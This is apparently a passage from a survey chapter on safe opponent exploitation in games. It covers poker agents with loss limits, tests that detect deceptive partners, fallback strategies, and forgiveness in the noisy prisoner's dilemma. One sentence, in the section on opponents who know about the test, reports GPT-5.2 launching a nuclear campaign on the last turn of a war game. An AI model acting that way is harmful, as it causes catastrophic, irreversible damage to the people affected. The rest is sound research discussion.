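A single value of *p* treats every part of the model as equally reliable. In poker, an agent sees its opponent's first decision in almost every hand, but may never see how the opponent responds to a third raise with a weak pair. This caused problems in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009), where the models assumed that the opponent would call in any situation not yet observed. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the agent both more exploitable and less successful against the real opponent. A million games of the opponent playing against itself did not help either, because it avoided whole parts of the game. Good results required records of the opponent playing a program that called and raised at random, which pushed it into situations it would otherwise have avoided.

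Their solution, the *data-biased response*, gives each situation its own probability that the opponent must follow the model. One version uses

*P*max × *n* / (*s* + *n*),

where *n* is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act in that situation, *P*max is the most it will ever trust the model, and *s* sets how quickly trust builds up. With *s* = 1 and *P*max = 1, the agent trusts the model half the time after one observation and 90% of the time after nine. In a situation it has never observed, it assumes that the opponent will do its worst.

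Data-biased responses worked with any amount of data. After only 100 or 1,000 games they gained very little, but as long as *P*max was below 1 they also became only slightly more exploitable. They even gained when the data came from games the opponent had played against itself. The invented calls were only part of the problem, because a version that gave full weight to the observed frequencies in any situation seen at least once still did badly, and a frequency estimated from one or two observations can be just as misleading.

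### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A limit on exploitability applies to each round, so the permitted losses can add up over a match. McCracken and Bowling addressed this by adjusting the limit as play continues. According to Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, the limit for round *n* is the previous limit plus 1/*n*, plus whatever the agent's last strategy earned above the value of the game against the opponent's actual move. The 1/*n* terms add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, so the average loss they permit shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes this as a serious drawback for matches of fixed length, since the guarantee is only complete as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

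Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm introduced a stricter rule with no free allowance. Their agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and an allowance of zero. If the opponent makes a move that earns the agent more on average than the value of the game, the agent adds the difference, called a *gift*, to its allowance. It can then play any strategy whose exploitability is no larger than the allowance. Over the whole match, its average payoff therefore never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* recounts an earlier conjecture that no method could exploit an opponent without risking this guarantee.

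Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even against the equilibrium strategy of random play. Even if an opponent plays rock every time, the agent's allowance stays at zero and it can never leave the equilibrium, however obvious the opponent's habit becomes.

Suppose the opponent can also forfeit a round, losing 0.3 whatever the agent does. One forfeit gives the agent an allowance of 0.3, and it can switch to the strategy in the earlier table with an exploitability of 0.1. If the opponent then plays rock, that strategy earns 0.2 on average and the allowance rises to 0.5. If the opponent plays paper or scissors, the allowance falls to 0.2. If the opponent really does play rock half the time, the allowance grows by an average of 0.05 per round, so one forfeit can allow a long period of exploitation.

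When deciding how much it can risk, the agent has to count its average winnings, because its actual winnings include luck. Suppose it plays one round of rock-paper-scissors at random and, if it wins, risks that point by playing paper in the next round. It wins the first round a third of the time, and an opponent who knows the plan then plays scissors and takes the point back. The agent also loses the first round a third of the time, and the plan does nothing to recover that point, so it loses a third of a point on average.

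### Checking the finished strategy

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) let an agent calculate the exploitability of each new strategy before using it. They tested the method mainly on Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker with six cards and two betting rounds. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and has a fixed loss limit of 0.15 chips per hand.

The agent first sorts its opponent's decisions into 12 groups, by betting round, hand strength and whether the opponent is facing a raise, and tracks 30 frequencies, such as how often the opponent folds a weak hand to a raise. For each frequency it keeps a *confidence sequence*, a range that should contain the true figure at every point in the match. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single look at the data, so an agent that checked one after every hand would eventually have a false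 alarm far more than 5% of the time. Confidence sequences are wider to allow for this. Across all 30 sequences, the chance of even one false alarm during a match is at most 5%, provided the opponent's strategy is fixed and some simplifying assumptions hold.

The agent next builds a cautious model of the opponent. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole range lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then uses the end of the range closest to equilibrium. Where it has found no weakness, it assumes equilibrium play. For example, if an equilibrium player would call 20% of the time and the range for this opponent is 35% to 65%, the agent predicts that the opponent will call 35% of the time, although its best estimate would be about 50%.

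At six points in an 800-hand match, the agent uses this model to solve for data-biased restricted responses, with *p* chosen from a list running from 0 to 0.9. It starts with the current *p* and tries at most two higher values. For each candidate strategy, it computes the opponent's best reply over the entire game, which gives the strategy's exact exploitability. If this is within the limit, the agent adopts the strategy and plays it unchanged. Otherwise, it discards the strategy, and if even the current *p* now fails, it lowers *p*.

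If *B* is the exploitability of the strategy the agent adopts, then against every possible opponent

agent's average payoff ≥ value of the game − *B* ≥ value of the game − 0.15.

The agent uses the model to help produce the candidate, but not to calculate *B*. If the model is wrong, the agent may choose a strategy that earns nothing or loses a little, but its average loss cannot exceed the limit. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and changes its own in response.

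Li and Huang argue that earlier guarantees weaken when the model is wrong, because those guarantees come from how the strategy was built. This claim is too strong for McCracken and Bowling's limit, which also holds against every opponent. It is a fairer criticism of fixing *p* in advance, since the same *p* can make the strategy much more exploitable with one model than with another.

The guarantee is also weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's. With a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, an agent could lose 120 chips on average over 800 hands. In return, the agent can start exploiting an opponent who has never given it a gift.

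### What the check achieved

Li and Huang compared the methods against 24 simulated opponents. Half played the equilibrium except for one or two blunders, and the other half deviated from it slightly almost everywhere. The yes-or-no gate in the table plays the equilibrium and tests a suspected weakness in one hand out of ten. It switches to a full best response only when its winnings from those tests confirm the weakness. Gains are measured in chips per hand over the last fifth of each match.

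| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model in half of the hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | not checked |

Their method gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, but the gate is a weak baseline because it seldom gathered enough evidence to act. The fixed restricted response gained almost as much as their method and also stayed within the limit, though nothing in its design guaranteed this. On a subset of six opponents, fixing *p* at 0.7 instead raised the exploitability to 0.248. The check therefore adds little to the average gain, and its main benefit is that the designer doesn't have to find a safe *p* by trial and error.

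A strategy that played the best response in half of the hands gained slightly more, but had an exploitability nearly 14 times the limit. A best response can be extreme even when the model is close to equilibrium. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 34% of the time and the other moves 33% each, the best response is to play paper every time, which gains 0.01 and has an exploitability of 1.

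Li and Huang also let hostile opponents attack the agent for 36,000 hands across three games. In every hand, its average loss stayed within the calculated exploitability, allowing for small rounding errors in the solver. One opponent faked a weakness, then punished the agent for exploiting it. Against this opponent, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the limit. The formula already guarantees such results, so the attacks mostly confirm that the program implements it correctly.

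On average, the method earned 18% of what it could have earned with perfect knowledge, and it profited from 13 of the 24 opponents. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but an 800-hand match supplies only 40 to 155 for each group of decisions. In separate tests with the 12 slightly flawed opponents, the agent acted on weaknesses in one of them after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. It lost about 0.002 chips per hand against two of those seven, which shows that a mistaken model can cause a small loss within the limit.

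Rare blunders can be even harder to confirm. In a version of Leduc poker with five card ranks instead of three, three opponents had weaknesses worth about 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter, but these weaknesses came up so seldom that the agent gained nothing in 800 hands.

### Games too large to solve

To calculate exploitability exactly, the agent has to consider everything the opponent could do in every situation. Leduc hold'em has 288 situations that a player can tell apart, and the calculation takes about three milliseconds. Limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 game states. Johanson and colleagues reduced these to 6.45 billion by treating similar hands as identical, but they note that exploitability in the reduced game can differ from exploitability in the real one.

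An approximate search for the opponent's best reply cannot replace an exact one. If the search finds a reply that wins 0.1, the exploitability is at least 0.1, but another reply may win far more. Enforcing a loss limit requires an upper bound on the exploitability, which Li and Huang leave for future work.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, consider the traditional idea of safety too strict for large games, because strategies computed for such games are usually somewhat exploitable even when they aren't designed to exploit an opponent. They suggest a less demanding standard, which is reasonable for an agent whose alternative is an imperfect strategy anyway. But the designer then knows only that exploiting the opponent adds little to the agent's possible losses, not how large those losses could be.

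### Learned exploiters

Two poker agents from 2026 learn to exploit opponents through training, without solving a new game for each one. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a neural network that reads the complete record of earlier hands against the current opponent. The agent trained against strong versions of itself, older versions and a set of simple players with typical human faults, such as raising with almost any hand. In Leduc hold'em, it won about 1.10 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand from the faulty players in its training and 1.16 from 12 new ones. Its winnings fell by half when the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, which shows that it had learned to adapt to each opponent.

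*StratFormer*, by Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), first learns to predict opponents while playing an equilibrium strategy, then learns to exploit them. During training, it moves further from the equilibrium against weaker opponents. Against 12 new opponents in Leduc hold'em, it gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play. Most of this gain came from one wildly aggressive player, without whom the average is about 0.04. It did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12, including a loss of 0.171 to a player who called slightly too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it tried to bluff this player, who rarely folds. Its results are not directly comparable with those of Murgoci and colleagues' agent, because the two agents faced different opponents and Murgoci and colleagues report total winnings instead of the gain over equilibrium.

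Both teams tested safety by having their agents play against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem nearly broke even, and StratFormer lost about 0.05 per hand. This test can miss serious weaknesses because an equilibrium player does not try to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper breaks even against an equilibrium player, even though it is as exploitable as possible. Leduc hold'em is small enough to solve, so the researchers could have measured the most that an opponent with full knowledge of each trained agent could win. The players they used to measure exploitation also did not adapt to the agent, so they could not set a trap like the one in Li and Huang's test.

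### Opponents with interests of their own

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent that maximizes its own payoff may not minimize the agent's. Damer and Gini therefore protect against these two kinds of opponent separately. Their agent assumes that its opponent follows the prediction with probability *w*, and otherwise works out the agent's strategy and best responds to it. The agent then chooses the strategy with the highest average payoff under this assumption, considering only strategies whose worst-case payoff is at most *r* below the maximin guarantee.

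In the joint-project game, an agent that joins with probability *x* gets 3(1 − *x*) in the worst case, so *x* can be at most *r*/3. Suppose the agent predicts that its partner will join 90% of the time. With *r* = 0.6, the agent can join at most 20% of the time. A partner who knew this would stay out, so joining is worthwhile only if the agent trusts its prediction enough (*w* above 0.83). With *r* = 3, the agent may join every time. A partner who knew that would join too, so the method recommends joining whatever *w* is.

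That last recommendation is risky, because the partner moves at the same time and may expect the agent to stay out. Damer and Gini acknowledge that neither player in their games commits first, and treat the assumption that one does as a convenient way to represent a clever opponent. The assumption works well when the opponent can learn the agent's strategy over many rounds. At a first meeting, the agent has to rely on *r* for protection.

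A limit on the worst case can also fail to restrict the agent. If the opponent has a move that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, every strategy has the same worst case, so the limit allows even the most reckless response to the prediction. The version of Ganzfried's safe equilibrium that uses a learned model of the opponent is an alternative that also works with several opponents.

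### Defences against human attackers

Researchers have tested these ideas on people in *security games*, in which a defender with too few guards sets the probability that each target is protected, and an attacker who has seen some of the patrols picks a target. The standard solution assumes that the attacker makes the best response to the defender's strategy. James Pita, Milind Tambe and colleagues published experiments in 2010 in which 218 people played 2,960 games based on security at Los Angeles International Airport. Their defence allowed for an attack on any target that was nearly best for the attacker, since people might choose imprecisely. It also assumed that people who had seen few patrols would believe the guards were spread more evenly than they really were. With both allowances, the defender earned significantly more than with the earlier methods.

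A year later, Rong Yang and colleagues used a quantal response model of the attacker instead, and their defence beat Pita's. Pita and colleagues responded in 2012 with a defence that needs no model of how people choose. It limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss. For example, if the multiple is 1 and an attacker gives up 2 points by choosing the wrong target, the defender loses at most 2 points compared with what it expected. This defence beat the quantal response defence even when Yang's team had plenty of data to fit their model.

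In 2013, Thanh Nguyen, Yang and colleagues improved the model by assuming that people weigh the chance of capture, the reward and the penalty in their own way, instead of calculating an average payoff. In 11,102 games with 547 people, the new defence did significantly better than Pita's. A robust defence can therefore outperform one based on a crude model of human attackers but do worse than one based on a better model. The defender also needs data on people like the attackers it will face, and this is harder to collect from smugglers or terrorists than from volunteers.

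Relying on a model of noisy attackers is risky because a few attackers may be very careful. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) measured this risk in randomly generated zero-sum games. An equilibrium strategy designed for an opponent with quantal errors was highly exploitable by a perfectly rational one. A restricted version, which allows for both kinds of opponent as a restricted Nash response does, was much less exploitable. A defender could use this approach to exploit the mistakes most attackers make while limiting the damage an expert can do.

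## Detecting a failed model during play and falling back

A loss limit protects an agent even if it never notices that its model is wrong. Such limits work best in two-player zero-sum games, where the agent can fall back on a strategy with a strong guarantee. In other games, an agent that keeps trusting a failed model can lose a little in every round, so it needs a way to notice that its partner fits none of the types it considers.

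### What Bayes' rule leaves out

Suppose a partner makes twelve offers in a row, each a share of a sum of money, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One type on the agent's list picks each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. If all twelve offers are 0.3 or less, that type is a poor explanation, because it would produce such a run with probability (4/11)^12, or about 5 in a million.

An agent using Bayes' rule does not detect this, because the rule uses the probability of the exact sequence. For a random sender, every sequence of twelve offers has probability (1/11)^12, so twelve low offers count against that type no more than any other twelve. Suppose the only other type on the list offers 0.5 with probability 0.9 and each other amount with probability 0.01. The low offers are about 300 billion times as probable under the random type, so the agent becomes practically certain that its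 partner is random. As *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* points out, a belief that favours one type does not show that the partner is of that type.

Bayes' rule calculates the total probability of the observed behaviour under all the listed types, then divides by it so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The new probabilities therefore don't show how small the total was. The total is also tiny for any long sequence, even when the list is right, so the agent can use it as a warning only if it knows how small the total would normally be.

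Language-model agents that model others in written notes need a similar check. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker agents with a memory file labelled their opponents' habits. Only 55.4% of the 56 labels were directionally correct, which is not significantly better than chance.

### A sender who poses as random

Alon and colleagues show how a partner can exploit this weakness in a repeated *ultimatum game*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as offered. If not, both get nothing.

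The receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two value only what they keep above a threshold, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. A threshold sender opens with an offer close to 0, raises it after a rejection, and repeats any offer that the receiver accepts. The receiver should at first reject a threshold sender's low offers to get higher ones. Rejecting a random sender's offers doesn't raise later ones, so the best response is to accept them all.

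The real sender also has a threshold, but it reasons one level deeper and can predict the receiver's beliefs. It opens with a fairly high offer, which suggests a random sender. If threshold senders choose as noisily as the receiver does, they open with 0.5 only about 0.4% of the time, compared with 9% for a random sender. The deeper sender then cuts its offers sharply, which a threshold sender would not do after an acceptance. The receiver stays convinced that the sender is random and keeps accepting. On average, the deeper sender keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if the sender's threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if it is 0.5. The receiver cannot add this sender to its list because its depth of reasoning is limited.

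### Testing each type separately

Alon and colleagues' remedy is to test whether each listed type could plausibly have produced what the receiver has seen. A *typicality test* examines the offers. For a type whose actions are independent of one another, it requires every action to satisfy

|observed share − expected share| ≤ δ × expected share,

where δ sets the tolerance. For a type that reacts to earlier rounds, the receiver simulates many games against that type and compresses each sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress well, so the type fails if the real sequence compresses much better or worse than the simulated ones.

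A *reward test* compares the receiver's total winnings with the totals in simulated games against each type. It can catch a sender whose offers vary enough to look random but are too low overall. It also rejects a type when the winnings are surprisingly high, although a designer can switch this off.

Once a type fails either test, the receiver excludes it for the rest of the game. When no type is left, the receiver switches to a fallback strategy and rejects every further offer, so both players get nothing. Game theorists call such permanent retaliation a *grim trigger*.

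In the simulations, the deeper sender knows exactly how the tests and the fallback work. It still poses as random, but it has to vary its offers and give away more. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The receiver did not necessarily earn more when the split was fairer. Alon and colleagues tried every combination of five settings for each test, with 50 runs per combination (a figure caption gives 20). Against the sender with the lower threshold, some combinations reduced the receiver's winnings only slightly compared with having no tests, but others cut them by more than half. The sender with the higher threshold dealt with the receiver only when the tests were lenient. Across the settings, the receiver's average winnings against the two deceivers ranged from almost zero to almost 0.5 per round, and no combination was best against every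 sender.

Strict tests were especially harmful against a sender who really was random. In one setting the paper illustrates, the reward test accepts only the middle 40% of simulated totals, so a truly random sender would fail any single check about 60% of the time. After a false alarm at the end of the third round, the receiver loses an average of 0.5 in each of the nine remaining rounds, or 4.5 of the 6 it could expect from the whole game. This loss brings no benefit, because a random sender does not respond to threats.

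### Checking a model again and again

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a more general test for any model that gives a probability for each action. As the partner acts, the agent also samples actions from the model, and it scores the real and simulated sequences by how well each fits the model's probabilities. One score compares the probability of each chosen action with that of the model's most likely action. The agent uses further simulated sequences, usually 50, to estimate how much the scores differ by chance. It rejects the model if a difference as large as the observed one would occur less than 1% of the time under a correct model (p < 0.01).

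With suitable scores, the test was right close to 100% of the time for partners whose action probabilities changed at random from round to round. A score based only on the overall frequency of each action missed most of the wrong models, because these frequencies even out in the long run for every such partner.

The results were worse with partners who reacted to the agent. In 78 small games, the test usually accepted correct models but often failed to reject wrong ones. A model may be wrong only about how the partner would react to moves the agent never makes, and no test of past behaviour can detect such an error. When the agent chose its moves at random, the test caught significantly more wrong models, though it still missed many when the partners were neural networks.

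Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured how often their test was right, averaged over 10,000 rounds. But an agent that falls back permanently needs a test that stays reliable however often the agent runs it, like the poker agent's confidence sequences in the previous section. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) builds such a test, in which an observer places imaginary bets against the model.

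Suppose the receiver in the ultimatum game starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. It bets that 80% of offers will be 0.3 or less, whereas a random sender would make such offers 36% of the time. Each low offer multiplies the money by 0.8/0.364 = 2.2, and each higher offer by 0.2/0.636 = 0.31. If the sender is random, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the receiver checks. If the sender opens high and then makes only low offers, the money passes 100 at the ninth offer.

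The receiver can run a separate bet against each type and fall back only when every bet has reached 100. If the true type is on the list, the chance of a false alarm is still at most 1%, because the bet against the true type would also have to reach 100.

Small deviations take much longer to detect. In one of Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, a predator was supposed to wander at random but sometimes chased its prey. The observer didn't know how often this happened, so it spread its bets over several possible rates. When the predator chased half as often, detection took about four times as long, as the theory predicts.

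Another version of the test needs no model of anyone's strategy. It checks whether some player would have earned more on average by always taking a different action, which would show that the players are not in equilibrium. Suppose a player is giving up 0.1 per round in a game with two players, two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the theorem guarantees that the test will detect this within about 10,000 rounds on average. Detection may be much faster in practice, but the guarantee is of little use in a short negotiation.

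The analysis of detection times also assumes that the deviating player behaves the same way throughout. If a partner changes partway through, its earlier record can delay detection. If the sender made typical random offers for 20 rounds, the receiver's imaginary money would fall to about 1/8,000, and raising the alarm would then take 18 low offers in a row instead of six.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for players who agree to cooperate and to punish permanently once a test detects cheating. It compares the test to anti-doping programmes, which check whether an athlete's biological record fits natural variation. A test that uses the whole record keeps the total risk of false punishment below a chosen limit, but its guarantees cover only cheaters who never change their strategy. A test that starts afresh in each block of rounds works against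 any pattern of cheating, but the total risk of a false alarm grows with every block. If the risk is 1% per block, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 blocks is about 63%.

An agent could run both kinds of test. Evidence from the whole record may justify a permanent fallback, while an alarm from a single block is better met with a temporary one.

### Letting confidence rise and fall

An agent can adjust its trust in a model continuously instead of choosing between full trust and a fallback. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, had a small flying robot do this with its predictions of a person's movements. The robot assumes that the person walks towards a known goal and follows the logit rule from the earlier sections. Fisac and colleagues treat the precision in that rule as a measure of how well the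 model is working, rather than of how rational the person is.

After each step the person takes, the robot updates its probabilities over about ten possible precisions. While the person walks straight to the goal, high precisions become more probable and the predicted path stays narrow. If the person turns aside, low precisions become more probable and the predicted area widens, so the robot keeps a greater distance. The robot gradually discounts older observations, so its confidence can recover.

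The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the robot flying among them. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. The adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while robots with fixed high or low confidence came closer and took longer to reach their destination. When people headed for a goal missing from the robot's list, all three robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive one arrived several seconds sooner. When the model was complete, all three did about equally well. The recorded people could not react to the robot, so the experiment did not test how the method works when people and robots adjust to each other.

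The robot updates its confidence by Bayes' rule, but so did the receiver in the ultimatum game, and that failed to protect it. Both agents consider a near-random type, which becomes the most probable when no other type fits the behaviour they observe. The robot keeps away from an agent that seems random, whereas the receiver accepts every offer. A catch-all type like this is therefore safe only if the best response to it is cautious.

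### Choosing the fallback

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player loses whatever the other gains, the natural fallback is the maximin strategy, because the payoff it guarantees does not depend on what the opponent does. Alon and colleagues tested it in such a game, where one player chooses a row and the other a column. Only the row player may know which of two payoff tables applies. In the first table, the top row pays the row player 4, 0 or 2, depending on the column, and the bottom row pays 4, 0 or −2.

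An honest row player would choose the top row and reveal which table applies, so the column player would choose the middle column and lose nothing. A deeper row player starts with the bottom row, as if the second table applied. This misleads the column player into choosing the left column and losing 4. A still deeper column player sees through the bluff and chooses the right column, which wins 2 from a row player who is still on the bottom row. A row player using the typicality test notices that no type on its list would play like this and falls back to the top row, which guarantees it at least 0. Both players then get 0.

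Maximin gives the receiver no protection in the ultimatum game. The sender can always offer nothing, so every strategy guarantees 0 and the receiver has no reason to reject a low offer. Threatening to withdraw can help because the sender also loses when the receiver rejects. But carrying out the threat costs the receiver whatever it would still have been offered, so the threat is useful only if the sender knows about it in advance and wants the dealings to continue. A designer who relies on withdrawal should announce the rule. Alon and colleagues suggest a warning first if the players can communicate, since the odd behaviour may have been an accident. (The next section covers strategies that forgive.)

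Withdrawing does less harm in the joint-project game, where staying out is also the maximin strategy. An agent that withdraws still gets 3 per round, and a willing partner loses 1.

A robot near people can slow down or keep more distance, then speed up again as its predictions improve. Stopping suddenly is not always safe, as the rear-end collisions with Zoox's vehicles showed. An agent delegated a task, such as buying a used bicycle, can pause before committing its user to anything and explain which prediction failed. The user may know something about the seller that the agent doesn't. Pausing to ask works when the delay does little harm and few agents ask at once. An agent also needs a plan for when nobody answers, as Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut showed.

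| Setting | Fallback | Works when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum game | Maximin strategy | The agent can compute it | Winnings from a weak opponent |
| Repeated mixed-motive dealings | Withdrawal, announced in advance | The partner wants the dealings to continue | Both sides lose after a false alarm |
| Moving among people | Slowing down or keeping more distance | There is room and time to do so gradually | Delay, or a collision if the robot brakes too hard |
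| Delegated task | Asking the user | The decision can wait and somebody is available | Delay, and a backlog if many agents ask at once |

### Opponents who know about the test

An opponent that reasons more deeply can predict what will trigger the alarm and stop just short of it. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Their sender learned to deceive more carefully rather than become honest.

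A deceptive opponent may not even need to know the agent's rules in advance. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) gives a method for deceiving a player whose learning rule is unknown but belongs to a known family. The deceiver experiments to find the approach that works best, and over a long game it is guaranteed roughly half the payoff it could have got by knowing the rule. The method is designed for players that remember only a fixed number of recent rounds, so a failed experiment does the deceiver no lasting harm. An agent that withdraws permanently does not forget in this way, although a deceiver could still practise on other copies of the same agent.

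The main reply to this objection is that an opponent who stays below the alarm threshold can take only a limited amount. To pass as random, a sender must make some generous offers and keep the receiver's total near what a random sender would give. Capitaine and colleagues prove a general version for payoffs between 0 and 1. If a player's action probabilities never differ from the agreed ones by more than ε in total, that player gains at most ε per round. By the same reasoning, the other players lose at most ε per round.

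This reply is convincing for long games with small stakes in each round. In a short game, the test can catch only large deviations, so an opponent can take a lot without being detected. The reply fails completely if one move can do most of the damage, as with GPT-5.2's nuclear campaign on the last turn of the war game, when detection would have come too late. An agent that faces such a risk has to limit how much it stakes on any single prediction, even while the other agent passes every test.

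## Responding to interference that may not be hostile

An agent can notice that its partner's behaviour doesn't fit its model of that partner without knowing why. If the partner keeps undoing the agent's work, it may be making a mistake, following orders that conflict with the agent's own, or trying to make the agent fail. Permanent withdrawal, the fallback in the ultimatum game, is the same response to all three. When two parties will deal with each other many times, withdrawing over a single accident can cause both a lasting loss.

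### Forgiving accidents

The usual model of this problem is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two tit-for-tat players, who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, cooperate as long as neither makes a mistake.

Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, study the noisy version of the game, in which a move occasionally comes out as the opposite of what the player chose. Suppose player A defects by accident. In the next round B copies the defection while A copies B's cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. A second accident may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In the long run all four combinations of moves are equally common, so each player averages

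(3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Making accidents rarer does not raise this long-run average, because the accidents that restore cooperation become rarer too.

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does badly at any level of noise, however low, and that some unconditional generosity fixes this without inviting exploitation. A *generous tit-for-tat* player always returns cooperation, and forgives a defection with probability *g*. To see how large *g* can be, consider a partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The defection earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as

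2 ≤ 3 × (1 − *g*), or equivalently *g* ≤ 1/3.

A partner who always defects gets 5*g* + (1 − *g*) = 1 + 4*g* on average. This exceeds 3 only when *g* is above 1/2, so the stricter limit of 1/3 applies. That limit assumes a very long game. If each round has only a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, the partner has less to fear from retaliation, and the limit falls to about 0.24.

If *g*, the chance of forgiving a defection, is 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one player forgives. If 1% of moves go wrong, two such players average about 2.97 points per round.

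Tit-for-two-tats is more tolerant than tit-for-tat because it retaliates only after two defections in a row, but a partner can exploit it by defecting every other round and average 4 points per round. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that generous tit-for-tat avoids this trade-off by forgiving at random.

A player using *contrite tit-for-tat* tracks whether it and its partner are in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against a partner in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. The contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. After an accidental defection, it therefore cooperates while its partner retaliates for one round, and both players then return to cooperation.

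Contrite tit-for-tat works only if the players agree on who is in the wrong, which requires public information about each other's standing. Suppose A mistakenly believes that B has defected. A retaliates, which B sees as an unprovoked attack, so B retaliates too. Each considers itself the injured party, so neither is contrite, and both keep defecting until another error interrupts them. Generous tit-for-tat recovers from this kind of mistake as easily as from an accidental defection.

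| Strategy | Average against a copy of itself, with 1% of moves going wrong | Average against a partner who always defects, without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (*g* = 1/3) | 2.97 | 0.67 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1 |
| Pavlov (switch moves after getting 0 or 1) | 2.95 | 0.5 |
| Defect forever after one defection | about 1 | 1 |

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the generous, contrite and Pavlov strategies through tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. The generous strategy was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but the contrite strategy was even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players that had.

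The last column of the table shows the points each strategy loses against a real exploiter. Tit-for-tat and contrite tit-for-tat lose 1 point in the first round and then do as well as any strategy can against constant defection. The generous player keeps losing a third of a point per round. The limit of 1/3 deters a partner who wants points, since always defecting earns 2.33 per round instead of the 3 from cooperating, but it doesn't deter a partner who wants to do harm.

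Even so, the generous strategy is usually the better choice. With a 1% error rate, it averages 2.92 against a tit-for-tat partner, 0.67 more than tit-for-tat would. An agent choosing between the two should therefore be generous unless it is more than about two thirds sure that it faces a constant defector. That threshold would be much lower if a single defection could do permanent damage.

People seem to retaliate less readily when a partner's defection may be an accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with one move in eight reversed at random. Players knew when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games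 without noise. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and the successful strategies were lenient. But when the gains from cooperation were so small that constant defection was the only equilibrium, it earned the most.

Klapwijk and Van Lange argue in *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations* that generosity also communicates trust, which people need to cope with a partner who sometimes behaves worse than intended. If so, the calculation above understates the value of generosity.

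### Spirals and failures of deterrence

A partner can also do harm out of fear. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two ways states come into conflict. In a *spiral*, both want only to be safe, but each mistakes the other's defences for preparations to attack and builds up its own. Each knows that it means no harm and assumes the other knows this too, so it can explain the other's build-up only as aggression. In a failure of deterrence, a state that does want to expand concludes that nobody will stop it. People often cite the lead-up to the First World War as a spiral and the appeasement of Hitler as a failure of deterrence.

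Frightened and aggressive opponents call for opposite remedies because they react differently to the same act. A concession calms a frightened opponent but teaches an aggressive one that pressure works. A threat restrains an aggressive opponent but confirms a frightened one's fears. Much of the argument between those who favour firmness and those who favour reassurance is therefore about what the opponent wants, which its behaviour may not reveal. Jervis later added that states can escape the dilemma more easily when defensive measures look different from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming anybody or having to work out the opponent's motives first.

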